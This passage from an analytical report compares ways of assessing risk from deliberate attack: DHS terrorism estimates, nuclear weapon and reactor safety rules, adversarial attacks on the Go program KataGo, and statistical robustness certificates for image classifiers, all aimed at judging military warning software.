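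The result then depends on which sets of probabilities are on the list. If there is only one, the method gives the same answer as Ezell's. If the list includes every conceivable set, the method becomes worst-case planning, with the drawbacks that DHS described. For any list between these extremes, the defender has to be confident that it includes the true probabilities. That also takes knowledge of the attacker, though less than choosing a single number would.

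### The department's practice

DHS said in 2008 that it had already adopted several of the council's recommendations in that year's assessment, such as counting indirect economic losses, and had budgeted for work on decision analysis in fiscal year 2009. The 2008 assessment still reported relative risks, calculated slightly differently. When the final review appeared that September, DHS promised to incorporate "all credible, substantiated and actionable recommendations" in later assessments, which were due every two years. It did not promise to stop asking experts how likely terrorists were to make each choice. In 2011 Brown and Cox complained that DHS was still promoting a form of probabilistic risk assessment that used expert judgments in place of a model of the attacker's decisions, and that it required grant applicants to submit charts plotting threat against consequence.

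## Nuclear weapons and reactors: numerical limits for accidents, defined threats for attacks

The Department of Homeland Security estimated probabilities for terrorists' choices, but the agencies responsible for American nuclear weapons and reactors have mostly avoided doing so. They set numerical limits for accidents. For attacks, they describe an attacker or a forbidden act and require defenses that can stop the attacker or prevent the act.

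### One in a billion and one in a million

In the mid-1960s, a typical requirement for an American warhead limited the chance that a random component failure would cause a nuclear detonation to one in a million. Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, explains that the number had no unit, so it could have meant per weapon, per year or for the whole stockpile. Carl Walske, who chaired the Pentagon's committee for dealing with the weapons laboratories, calculated that a per-weapon limit would allow about a one in 100 chance of at least one accidental detonation among 10,000 weapons, which no official could have defended.

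Engineers at Sandia, the laboratory that designs most of a weapon's non-nuclear parts, had meant one in a million per accident. On March 14, 1968, Walske issued separate limits for ordinary conditions and for accidents. They apply before launch or, for a bomb, before the crew sends the signal that prepares it for arming:

| Environment | Highest permitted chance of a nuclear detonation |
|---|---|
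| Normal storage and operation | 1 in 1 billion per weapon over its lifetime |
| Abnormal, such as a crash or fire | 1 in 1 million per weapon in each accident |

For 10,000 weapons in normal conditions, the total risk is 10⁴ × 10⁻⁹, or one in 100,000, which Stevens calls "probably an acceptable level of risk". The choice of limit was partly political. An earlier military study had assumed that the public would tolerate accidental explosions about as often as major natural disasters, and proposed a limit of one in 125 a year for atomic bombs.

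These Walske criteria are still in use. The Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapons Systems* (2023) uses the same two numbers and applies them to any nuclear yield above the equivalent of four pounds of TNT. It also limits the chance of an inadvertent programmed launch of a ground-based missile to one in a trillion over the missile's lifetime.

A separate rule covers the high explosive that surrounds a weapon's nuclear core. A full nuclear explosion requires the high explosive to compress the core evenly, but an impact or fire is likely to set it off at one point. A weapon is one-point safe if the chance of a nuclear detonation in that case is less than one in a million. Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* attributes this requirement to Walske as well. The limit applies once the explosive has gone off at one point, whether the cause was a crash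 or a saboteur's bullet.

The other two limits cover only detonations caused by malfunctioning components, "in the absence of any input signals except for specified signals" such as those used for monitoring. A weapon could therefore meet both limits and still detonate if a thief obtained the codes and sent it a correct arming signal, because no component would have malfunctioned.

### How designers argue for one in a million

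Under the zero-failure rule, showing with 95 percent confidence that a weapon meets the accident limit would take three million accidents without a nuclear detonation. *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang, 2012) counts 32 American nuclear weapon accidents, none of which produced a nuclear detonation. In several of them, the weapon's nuclear core was not installed. Even if all 32 had been equally severe tests of a modern weapon, they would show only that the chance of a nuclear detonation was below about 9 percent per accident.

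Designers therefore build the argument from the weapon's parts. Their approach, Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety, dates from Sandia's work after 1968. Metal barriers keep stray electricity away from the components that can set off the weapon. A switch called a strong link controls the path through each barrier and lets electricity through only after receiving a complicated signal that an accident is extremely unlikely to produce. If the switch receives a wrong signal, it locks permanently.

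A hot enough fire will eventually destroy the barriers and strong links. The weapon therefore also contains a weak link, a part that it cannot work without and that fails at a much lower temperature. Wolfgang compares the strong link to a steel combination lock and the weak link to an ice cream bar.

Suppose two strong links each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing to block the signal. If they fail independently, the chance that both fail is one in a million. A third independent switch reduces it to one in a billion. In Wolfgang's example of an accident with a downed power line, the designers assume the third switch is already broken, and the two strong links still meet the accident limit.

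Testers can check a figure of one in 1,000 directly, but Wolfgang says that checking one in a million this way would use up far more parts than the factories would ever make for the weapons.

The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent, and in Knight and Leveson's tests, the failures of separately written programs were not. Weaver warns that independence becomes harder to achieve as a design becomes more complex. A single accident can also defeat several safeguards. When a bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961, the breakup and fall disabled or activated three of the four safety mechanisms on one of its two bombs, according to a Sandia memo that Weaver cites. If each mechanism had failed independently with probability 10⁻³, the chance of losing exactly three would have been about four in a billion. The bomb was an older design without strong or weak links,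 but calculations for newer designs also assume independence.

Sandia's safety engineers distrusted such calculations too. Stevens, who led their new department, had heard colleagues complain about contractors who claimed probabilities as small as 10⁻¹¹ without supporting accident data. His staff tried using Sandia's fastest scientific computer to analyze the wiring of an imaginary electric stove and found far too many possible failure paths to examine.

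He wanted a design whose safety did not depend on probabilistic arguments. Engineers would put the hardware on a table, predict how it would behave in a fire or crash, and invite skeptics to prove them wrong. Tests soon showed that the plastic around circuit boards could char in a fire and conduct electricity between circuits that were designed to be separate. After about five units of a new weapon had been built, Sandia's managers had them recalled so that engineers could add fuses.

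This makes the case for one in a million stronger than multiplication alone would, because the case also depends on physical facts such as which part melts first. Converting the stockpile took decades. Walske had expected his limits to add nothing to the time or cost of developing weapons, but Weaver reports that only half the stockpile had the new safety design in 1990. *Nuclear weapon safety*, an article on an expert panel's recommendations, says that most weapons then in the stockpile would have to be modified or retired to meet modern criteria. Some lacked the data needed for a credible safety analysis.

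### Deliberate unauthorized use

Around 1969, Stevens tried to extend the numerical method to deliberate acts. He was considering a device that would destroy a weapon by setting off its high explosive if someone tried to bypass its locks. This would scatter plutonium, so he asked a task group how much of this risk the public would accept. The group concluded that any acceptable limit would be too strict for a practical design to meet. Deliberate unauthorized acts proved "especially troublesome", and the work stopped.

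The current rules require safeguards against deliberate acts but don't set a numerical limit for them as they do for accidents. The Department of Defense's *DoDI 3150.02* (2024) has four standards for nuclear weapons. One calls for measures to prevent deliberate arming or launch without proper orders, and another for measures against unauthorized actions "by physical or digital means". The U.S. Department of Energy's *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2015) acknowledged that "prevent" implies an absolute assurance, "which cannot be guaranteed".

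The U.S. Department of Energy approved new orders on August 5, 2026. Its *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026) lists preventing deliberate unauthorized use as an aim, alongside preventing unintended detonation. The new edition of its *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2026) also covers the danger that somebody might stop the weapons from working when the president orders their use.

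Under a more specific Air Force rule, no two independent human errors or unauthorized acts may be enough to authorize, arm, launch or release a weapon before an authorized operation begins. The Air Force gives no probability for this. Its table of numerical limits has "Not applicable" in the row for authorization, the step that unlocks a weapon for use. According to a note, safety studies of aircraft must assume somebody has already unlocked the weapon, so designers cannot count the lock as protection against accidents.

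The two-act rule implies a threat model, which is a statement of what the adversary is assumed to know, want and be able to do. In this model, the adversary can carry out two unauthorized acts. Reviewers can test a design by looking for a pair of acts that would defeat it, and finding one shows that the design breaks the rule. But a design that passes may still fail against a conspiracy that can carry out three such acts.

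In the period Stevens describes, analysts from a military agency or a contractor looked for ways to launch a missile without authority, and a safety group then judged whether the safeguards were adequate. In the early 1980s, one such group considered an exercise in which crews would count down to one second before launching the Army's Pershing II missile, with a real warhead and live motor igniters in place. The exercise would use simulated codes, and the warhead's coded lock would stay closed. Stevens, the group's technical adviser, drafted a statement that the safeguards were inadequate against both accidental detonation and deliberate launch, but the group rejected it by five votes to two.

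Sandia also studied whether software could be trusted as a safeguard. Between 1983 and 1985, a team there repeatedly broke the security codes in military and commercial software. One member, James Gosler, wrote a program, announced that it contained a malicious routine, and challenged teams of specialists to find it. They failed, and he then demonstrated the routine. Stevens thought this showed that Sandia could not rely on software with very high confidence to keep a weapon safe. Unlike the buyer of a warning classifier, the specialists knew that the code they were examining contained a malicious routine.

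### The attacker a reactor must defeat

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American civilian reactors, uses probabilistic risk assessment for accidents. The government's 1975 Reactor Safety Study, the first full application of the method to reactors, estimated the chance of a core melting at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, but did not cover sabotage. The NRC's current benchmarks are one in 10,000 per year for serious core damage and one in 100,000 for a large early release of radioactive material. Analysts calculate a reactor's accident frequencies from the failure rates of pumps, valves and generators, for which the industry has decades of records.

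For attacks, the NRC uses a design basis threat, a description of the attacker that a plant's defenses must be able to defeat. Section 73.1 of its regulations, which took roughly its present form in 2007, describes well-trained attackers who are willing to kill and die and who know which equipment to destroy. They may attack in several groups, carry automatic weapons and explosives, and have help from an employee. The plant must also be ready for a vehicle bomb on land or water and for a cyberattack. The number of attackers and the details of their weapons are secret.

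The NRC assumes this attack will happen and asks whether the guards would defeat it, so it does not need to estimate how likely the attack is. Since 2005, Congress has required the NRC to test this through force-on-force exercises at each nuclear power plant at least once every three years. A trained team plays the attackers, usually with laser equipment instead of live ammunition. The team tries to reach and "destroy" a target set, a combination of equipment whose loss would probably damage the reactor core or the spent fuel. If the exercise exposes a serious weakness, the plant has to correct it or put temporary protection in place.

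The mock attackers choose their route and look for gaps in the defense, so the exercise tests the guards against an intelligent opponent. It is still an imperfect imitation of a real attack, because the plant knows roughly when the mock attackers are coming and safety rules limit what either side can do.

Exercises are also too few to show that guards have a high success rate. Suppose a plant's guards have won all of their last 20 mock attacks. If the attackers had the same chance of success each time, the zero-failure formula would give an upper limit of about 14 percent for that chance, at 95 percent confidence. But the chance changes because both sides learn from each exercise. The exercises are therefore better at finding weaknesses than at measuring how safe a plant is.

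### Two appeals courts on the risk of terrorism

The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major decisions before making them. In December 2002, in a case about a planned Utah storage site for spent nuclear fuel, the NRC ruled that these studies need not cover terrorism. It reasoned that an attack was too speculative and too remote a consequence of granting a license, and that any analysis would be meaningless because the risk could not be determined. It added that the law did not require a worst-case study and that a public review was the wrong place to discuss secret security measures.

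The NRC applied the same reasoning to a spent fuel storage facility at the Diablo Canyon plant in California. A local group sued, and in *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. NRC* (2006) the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit rejected all four of the NRC's reasons. The judges pointed out that the NRC had ordered extensive security improvements after the attacks of September 11, 2001, so it plainly did not consider the risk insignificant. It could therefore discuss the environmental effects of an attack without an exact probability.

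The ruling required the NRC to reconsider, but not to calculate the likelihood of an attack. Its staff studied the consequences of plausible attacks on the store and again found no significant environmental effect. In 2011, the same court let that finding stand.

The Third Circuit reached a different result in 2009, when New Jersey challenged the Oyster Creek reactor's license renewal. It held that renewing a license is not a close enough cause of the damage from a terrorist air attack, because the terrorists' decision to attack comes in between. It also accepted that the NRC had already examined the consequences of such an attack by concluding that sabotage would do no more harm than the severe accidents the agency had studied. The court therefore did not need to decide whether the risk of terrorism can be quantified.

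Both cases separate the probability of an attack from its consequences. Engineers can estimate how much radiation would escape from a damaged fuel container without knowing who might damage it, or whether anyone will. The Ninth Circuit's argument about quantification seems stronger, since the NRC already had to judge the threat to write its security rules. The Third Circuit answered a narrower question about legal responsibility.

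The NRC has since included terrorism in environmental reviews only for sites in the western states that the Ninth Circuit covers. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court told judges to defer more to agencies about the scope of such reviews, so a future case like the one over Diablo Canyon will probably be harder to win.

### Attackers stronger than the rule describes

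Even if a plant's guards reliably defeat the attacker described in Section 73.1, that does not show they could defeat an attacker with twice as many people. The description does not include an attack by aircraft, and the Ninth Circuit upheld that omission in 2009. But the NRC adopted a separate rule that year requiring designers of new reactors to assess the impact of a large airliner.

The attacks included in the defined threat also depend on who should pay for the defense. Since 1967, a regulation has excused reactor owners from designing their plants to withstand attacks by enemies of the United States, including foreign governments. The reasoning is that defending against such attacks is the job of the armed forces, and that a private company could not afford it.

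The NRC's description of the attacker can change for reasons unrelated to any real attacker. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its reactor security rules to reduce unnecessary burdens and respond to credible risks, with final rules due by November 2026. If the NRC described a weaker attacker, every plant would find its exercises easier to pass without being any safer.

Even so, a defined threat is easier to challenge than a probability that an expert has chosen privately. A critic can argue, for example, that the rule should include aircraft or that there are too few mock attackers. A government could define a threat for warning software in the same way, but it could not leave out foreign governments, because the software exists to detect their attacks.

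## A Go program that beats champions and loses to a strategy found by search

Researchers can attack a copy of a program a million times, while a reactor's guards may face one mock attack in three years. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked KataGo this way. KataGo is a free program that plays the board game Go better than any human champion. They trained a second program to beat it, and that program won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo, even though it loses to human amateurs.

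The result, first posted in 2022, is a measured case of a learned system that does very well on typical inputs (average-case performance) and terribly on the inputs that are worst for it (worst-case performance).

### KataGo's expected record

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19. A player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. The program KataGo chooses its moves with a neural network that gives each possible move a probability and estimates who will win. Before moving, it also searches likely continuations. Each position added to the search is called a visit, and more visits make the program stronger but slower. The version that Wang and colleagues attacked had learned from 56.6 million games against itself.

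They estimated its strength partly through another program, ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. As with guards who win 20 mock attacks, this record puts ELF OpenGo's chance of losing a game to such players below about 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

Games between programs support a stronger claim. In the Elo rating system, a player rated D points below an opponent should win this share of their games:

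1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

The best human had a rating of 3,845, and Wang and colleagues estimated KataGo's at about 4,500 with 512 visits per move. At those ratings, the best human should win about one game in 44, and a beginner practically none. The best human should win even fewer at 4,096 visits, the setting of their main test.

These predictions concern ordinary opponents. Let L(o) be the chance that KataGo loses to opponent o, and Q(o) the probability that o is its next opponent. Then:

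average-case chance of losing = Σ Q(o) × L(o), for all opponents o

worst-case chance of losing = the largest L(o)

If one opponent in a million beats KataGo every time, that opponent adds only one in a million to KataGo's average loss rate, but the worst-case chance of losing is 1. The ten-input classifier had the same gap between its average and worst-case failure rates.

### Capturing a ring of stones

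The attacking program began by playing at random against a fixed copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, and when it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers first trained it against an early, weak version of KataGo and switched to a stronger one whenever the attacking program won often enough.

The researchers' first attacking program exploited the rule that two passes in a row end the game. It won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without search, by getting KataGo to pass while behind on points. The researchers then blocked such passes, and the attacking program lost all of its next 1,000 games. They trained another program against the corrected KataGo, and that program found a different weakness.

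The second attacking program builds a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones. The attacking program then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it, which usually decides the game. KataGo's network estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

The attack won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. At ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on a good home computer, the attack still won 72 percent of 50 games. In each of five positions taken from games it had lost, KataGo chose a losing move even after searching a billion visits. More search does help, but searching longer with the same network does not reliably catch that network's mistakes.

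Training the attack took 2,223 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one V100 graphics processor running for a day). Wang and colleagues estimated that this was 14 percent of the computing used to train KataGo. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) used a higher estimate for KataGo's training, which lowers the share to 10 percent.

People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong Go player, learned it from the game records and won 14 of 15 games against the top-ranked KataGo bot on a public Go server, without a computer's help. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, which would normally make a human professional almost unbeatable. Other players have since used the attack against several other leading programs. The attacking program played more than 2,300 games on the same server and ranked as a novice.

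### Random sampling and guided search

KataGo can beat champions despite this weakness because ordinary opponents hardly ever set up these rings. It learned from games against itself, in which both sides misjudged rings in the same way and neither had learned to set the trap, so its training did little to correct the mistake. Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before, although professionals had practiced with the program since 2019.

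If ordinary play produces a failure with probability p per game, finding one by random sampling takes 1/p games on average. Nobody has measured p for lost rings, so KataGo's 56.6 million training games can only illustrate the scale. If none of them had contained such a loss, the zero-failure rule would put p below about 1 in 19 million, and random sampling would take at least about 19 million games on average. But some of those games may have contained lost rings, and KataGo kept changing as it learned.

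The attacking program trained on 1.01 million games, about a nineteenth as many as random sampling would need to find one loss. The saving in computing time was smaller, because each of its games took about eight times as much computing as one of KataGo's training games. But guided search produced a strategy that wins nearly every time, rather than a single lost game. The computing time it needs also need not depend on p, because the attacking program builds the rings itself. If rings were a thousand times rarer in ordinary play, random sampling would take a thousand times longer.

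An attacker needs far fewer attempts with feedback after each step. Suppose, for example, that an attack takes ten correct steps, and a random choice gets each step right one time in ten. An attacker who learns only at the end whether the whole attempt worked needs ten billion attempts on average. An attacker who learns after each step whether that step was right needs about ten tries per step, or about 100 in all.

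KataGo's predicted replies gave the attacking program some of this step-by-step guidance. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) describes a more direct version, used against models that predict moves in a board game. The attacker plays whichever legal move makes the model give the highest probability to an illegal reply. An attacker who can read such probabilities can tell when a failure is getting closer.

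Wang and colleagues also tried simple strategies that involved no learning, such as playing random legal moves or mirroring KataGo's moves. None did well once KataGo used even four visits of search per move. Testers who had tried only these strategies would have reported that KataGo was hard to beat.

Even testers with the right method could have stopped too soon. Tseng and colleagues recall that the ring attack made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days, then suddenly found a strategy that worked against a searching KataGo. Against the version with the passing rule, at 4,096 visits, the attack won 65 percent of games after 750 GPU-days and 94 percent after 1,206. The chance of success per unit of effort varied greatly, as Littlewood and colleagues had feared it would for attacks in general.

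Tseng and colleagues define a program's resistance as the least computing time that anyone would need to train a successful attack. A successful attack gives only an upper limit on that minimum, since a cheaper one may exist. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), for instance, describes MADRID, a method that looks for failures in game-playing programs without training an opponent at all. The owner of a warning system needs a lower limit on the attacker's effort, which no number of successful attacks can provide. (Researchers have tried to prove limits on an attacker's success for image classifiers.)

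### Three defenses and the attacks that beat them

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions with a ring attack under way. By May 2023, according to the project's web page *Adversarial policies in Go*, the retrained network beat the original attacking program in 94.1 percent of 2,000 games even without search. Wang and colleagues then trained the attack further, and it won 47 percent of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

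Against the December 2023 network, Tseng and colleagues trained an improved ring attack and found a new "gift" attack. In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, and a rule against repeating positions stops it from recapturing. After Wu added positions from both attacks to the training, the ring attack's win rate fell from 65 percent to 3 percent, and the gift attack's from 91 percent to zero. But the researchers trained an older ring attack for 293 more GPU-days, less than 1 percent of the computation used to train KataGo, and it beat the May 2024 network in 75 percent of games.

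For the second defense, the researchers alternated between training an attack and training KataGo to resist it, over nine rounds. The final version usually beat all the attacks it had trained against, but lost to new ones.

The third defense replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. A convolutional network combines information from small neighborhoods of the board, while a transformer can relate distant parts directly. Wu had suggested that convolutional networks learn to judge groups by a local rule that fails on large groups. The transformer program reached roughly the level of top professionals but still lost to ring attacks.

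| Defense | Visits per move | New attack's win rate | Attack's total training, as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| Ring positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Ring and gift positions, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Ring and gift positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds, attack from an early start | 512 | 81% | 5% |
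| Nine rounds, attack from the final round | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The last column includes the computing time used for any earlier attack the researchers built on. The transformer's figure is so high because they had trained that program for only 563 GPU-days, and adapting the original ring attack to it took about 409 GPU-days.

The defenses did make attacks harder. The attack that won 81 percent of games against the nine-round version won only 4 percent when KataGo searched 4,096 visits. Blocking known attacks also took far less computing than finding them. Over the nine rounds, the researchers used 282 GPU-days for defense and 5,114 to find attacks. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program fully. But the defender has to find those attacks first, and the training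 can weaken ordinary play. At 4,096 visits, the original KataGo beat the nine-round version in 66 percent of games.

A human would see most of these attacks as versions of the same trick, and someone who can stop one can almost certainly stop the others. The networks' training against one attack did not carry over to the others as well. Similarly, a warning classifier retrained on one decoy may fail on another that an officer would consider nearly identical, so passing a test with the old decoy would be weak evidence that the classifier can handle new ones.

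### Newer networks

These results are for programs from 2022 to 2024, and KataGo has changed since then. According to a September 15, 2026 notice on the KataGo training website, training with new transformer models is fast and healthy. Nobody appears to have published a test of ring attacks on these models.

The 2024 transformer is a reason to expect that the newest KataGo networks are still vulnerable, but it was small and had little training, and Tseng and colleagues did not rule out that a much deeper one would solve the problem. They also cite another group's mixture of the two network types, which handled ring positions better but still misjudged some. Whether the newest KataGo is safe from rings is therefore an open question, which cannot be settled by its higher average strength.

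### Attackers without a copy

Wang and colleagues assumed that an attacker would have extensive access to its target. Their attacking program could not read the numbers inside KataGo's network, but it could run the network on any position. KataGo also did not change during a match, and the program could play it any number of times. These assumptions are realistic for software that anyone can download or a commercial product that an attacker can buy.

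A military would keep its warning classifier secret, so a foreign state could test it only by launching something and watching for a reaction. The state would rarely learn how the software had labeled the event. At ten launches a year, 1.01 million trials would take 101,000 years. The state would also need real rockets, decoys or false signals to produce the readings it wanted, while a Go program can play any legal move.

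In other ways Go is harder to attack than warning software. The rules allow only a few hundred moves at each turn, and the attacking program has to win a whole game against an opponent that answers each move, whereas a single misread event might be enough to cause a false alarm. Tseng and colleagues chose Go partly because they expected it to favor the defender.

A state without a copy of the warning software could still prepare its attack on a substitute and hope it also works on the real system. Wang and colleagues tested this kind of transfer in Go by running their attacking program, trained only against KataGo, against two other programs. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1 percent) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5 percent), still using KataGo's network to predict their moves. Without further training, it also won 2.5 percent of games against the 2024 transformer at 512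 visits.

A 6 percent success rate would probably be too low for a state hiding a real first strike, which would have one attempt and a 94 percent chance of discovery. A group hoping to cause a false alarm might accept that rate and try again. If its attempts were independent, about 11 would give it an even chance of at least one success. For the warning software, a 6 percent failure rate is also about 60 times the one-in-1,000 failure probability that British regulators accepted for reactor-shutdown software.

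Attacks transferred better between closely related networks. The ring attack on the May 2024 network won 35 percent of games at 65,536 visits against the December 2023 network, which it had never trained against. A stolen older version of a classifier could therefore be much more useful to a state designing an attack than a substitute built from scratch.

Human understanding helped even more. Pelrine beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits by applying the idea of the ring instead of repeating the program's moves, and other players beat Tencent's FineArt, whose code is not public. A state's engineers could likewise use a substitute to learn what kind of event confuses such classifiers, then design a decoy around it. But KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo all learned the same game by much the same method. Two countries' classifiers would learn from different sensors and simulations, so the Go experiments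 cannot show how many weaknesses they would share.

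## Statistical certificates for image classifiers under attack

The Go researchers measured how often particular attacks beat KataGo, but did not turn their results into a guarantee about it. Other researchers have tried to produce guarantees for image classifiers, which are learned programs that label pictures as, for example, "truck" or "stop sign". A warning classifier that works on infrared images would be similar. The best attempts give statistical guarantees, but for a narrower set of inputs than a buyer might assume.

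### Cells weighted by the operational profile

Testers usually report a classifier's error rate on a set of labeled pictures. In *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) find this rate unconvincing on its own, because a tiny change to a picture can change the label a classifier gives it. They want the estimate of p, the probability that the classifier mislabels the next input in use, to also account for the inputs close to each recorded one.

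Their method divides the space of possible inputs into small cells. If Qᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell i, and pᵢ is the probability that the classifier mislabels an input from that cell, then

p = Σ Qᵢ × pᵢ, for all cells i

This is the same sum over the failure set, grouped by cell. Zhao and colleagues estimate Qᵢ by smoothing a record of inputs into a continuous distribution, so that a cell near many recorded inputs gets a high probability. They estimate pᵢ by drawing random points from the cell, running the classifier on each and counting the errors.

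Counting errors requires knowing the correct labels of points that nobody has labeled. Zhao and colleagues rely on the observation that in standard image collections, pictures with different correct labels always differ by at least some minimum amount. If the cells are small enough, all the points in a cell should have the same correct label, so one labeled picture is enough to label them all.

Zhao and colleagues' main example comes from a challenge set by the company Siemens Mobility. Each input is a point in a square, and the classifier has to decide which of two colors it should have, as if it were a red or green traffic light. They divided the square into 250 × 250 cells and estimated p at 0.004891, or about one wrong label in 204. The plain average of pᵢ over all cells was lower, at 0.002982, because the errors cluster near the border between the colors, where inputs are also common.

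They also applied a simplified version to two standard image collections, one of handwritten digits and one of small color photographs:

| Inputs | Error rate on ordinary test inputs | Estimate of p from cells |
|---|---|---|
| Colored points | 1.8% | 0.5% |
| Handwritten digits | 2.4% | 3.7% |
| Small photographs | 8.5% | 23.4% |

For the photographs, the estimate is nearly three times the ordinary error rate, because the classifier often mislabels slightly altered versions of pictures it labels correctly. A buyer who saw only the ordinary error rate would not know about these additional errors.

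The error rate on the colored points is harder to explain. It should be close to p if the points came from the operational profile, but it is nearly four times the estimate of p. Zhao and colleagues take the low average over cells as a sign that the classifier is robust. Another possible cause is how they label empty cells, which contain no recorded input. In those cells, they treat the classifier's own most common answer as correct. With two possible labels, this rule can lower a cell's error count but never raise it. If the classifier gets every point in an empty cell wrong, for example, the rule counts every answer as correct.

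Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the vote fails where the classifier does worse than random guessing, and suggest paying people to label inputs in those regions. A warning classifier would probably have such regions. If it labels every launch of an unfamiliar missile "no attack", and no such launch is on record, the vote will count all those labels as correct.

The number of cells also grows exponentially with the number of values in the input. If the range of each value is divided into 250 parts, an input with two values has 62,500 cells and one with ten has about 10²⁴. Zhao and colleagues therefore compressed each image to 8 or 16 values and examined only the most probable cells. The 23,000 cells for the photographs still took about 43 hours of computing, at 6.74 seconds each.

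Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, extend the method to a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects equipment and a real wheeled robot that recognizes traffic signs. They show how to use the estimate of p in a fault tree, in which misclassifying an object leads to bad navigation, which brings the vehicle too close to a pipeline. They also question their own assumptions, noting for instance that developers usually collect similar numbers of examples from every category, so a training set may not resemble the operational profile.

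### Adversarial inputs at their natural frequency

The formula weights each cell by Qᵢ, so an adversarial input counts only in proportion to how often ordinary use would produce it, like the rare opponent who always beats KataGo. If a classifier mislabels every input in a cell that receives one ordinary input in a billion, that cell adds only 10⁻⁹ to p.

Adversarial inputs in a common cell can add just as little to the failure rate. Suppose one input in 1,000 falls in a certain cell, and the classifier mislabels a millionth of the cell's contents. Zhao and colleagues assume that inputs are spread evenly within a cell, so these errors also add 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶, or 10⁻⁹, to the failure rate, even though the adversary needs just one of them.

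An adversary who chose cells blindly in the colored-point example would cause an error about 0.3 percent of the time, compared with 0.5 percent in ordinary use. If he could find the cell with the highest pᵢ, he would cause an error with that probability.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues, who developed the method, exclude malicious inputs from *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (2021) because attackers' behavior is hard to predict with a distribution over inputs. They advise testers to look for the adversarial inputs that ordinary use is likely to produce. They think it would be unwise to spend the whole budget on faults as rare as those in IBM's software that would each cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of use.

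That is good advice for making a product more reliable. But an adversary has no reason to prefer common failures, and may prefer rare ones because the owner is less likely to have corrected them. A developer who follows the advice will lower p but may leave the adversary's best options available.

### PROSAC's guarantee for a named attack

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *PROSAC*, include the attack in the probability they estimate. An attack in their sense is a program that alters a picture to make the classifier mislabel it. It has a budget, which is the largest change it may make by some stated measure, such as the change to any single pixel. It also has settings, such as how many rounds of alteration it tries. For a picture drawn at random from ordinary use, the adversarial risk under settings s is

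R(s) = P(the classifier labels the original correctly and the altered version wrongly)

The owner cannot control which settings an attacker will use, so Feng and colleagues consider the largest risk on a finite list of settings:

R* = the largest R(s), for all s on the list

The user then chooses two tolerances. The first, α, is the highest adversarial risk the user will accept. The other, ζ, is the highest acceptable probability that the test will certify a classifier whose risk is above α. A classifier is (α, ζ)-safe under the attack if it passes a test for which

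P(the test certifies the classifier, given that R* > α) ≤ ζ

Like the 95 percent in a zero-failure test, ζ describes the test and not any particular classifier.

Adversarial risk leaves out pictures the classifier already gets wrong. A program that labels everything "dog" has an adversarial risk of zero, since no alteration will change its answer. A buyer therefore has to add the ordinary error rate to R* to find how often the classifier could be wrong during an attack.

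To run the test, the tester draws n labeled pictures at random and attacks each of them under every setting. If the attack succeeds on a share r of the pictures, with r below α, the tester calculates a p-value, which limits the chance of seeing so few successes if the true risk were above α. Feng and colleagues use the smaller of two limits:

exp(−n × h(r, α)), where h(r, α) = r ln(r/α) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − α))

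2.718 × P(at most nr successes in n independent trials that each succeed with probability α)

The classifier passes if the p-value for every setting is at most ζ. Testing many settings does not weaken the guarantee, because an unsafe classifier has at least one setting with a risk above α. The p-value for that setting will exceed ζ, and so block the certificate, with probability at least 1 − ζ.

The guarantee is called "finite-sample" because it holds for the number of pictures actually used, not only as that number grows without limit. If the attack never succeeds, r is zero and the condition becomes the zero-failure formula, (1 − α)ⁿ ≤ ζ. Certifying a small risk therefore takes as many pictures as before, and the tester has to repeat the work for every setting.

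Feng and colleagues set a much easier target in their experiment. They tested nine classifiers on 1,000 pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, with α at 0.10 and ζ at 0.05. A classifier passes by their formula if the attack succeeds on no more than 80 of the 1,000 pictures under any setting. They used four attack programs, two with full access to the classifier's internals and two without.

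Larger networks resisted the attacks better than smaller ones of the same type, and vision transformers did better than convolutional networks. Classifiers trained on adversarial inputs were generally more resistant too, but less accurate on ordinary pictures. These comparisons concern the four programs in the experiment. In Go, a transformer still lost to ring attacks after researchers adapted them to it.

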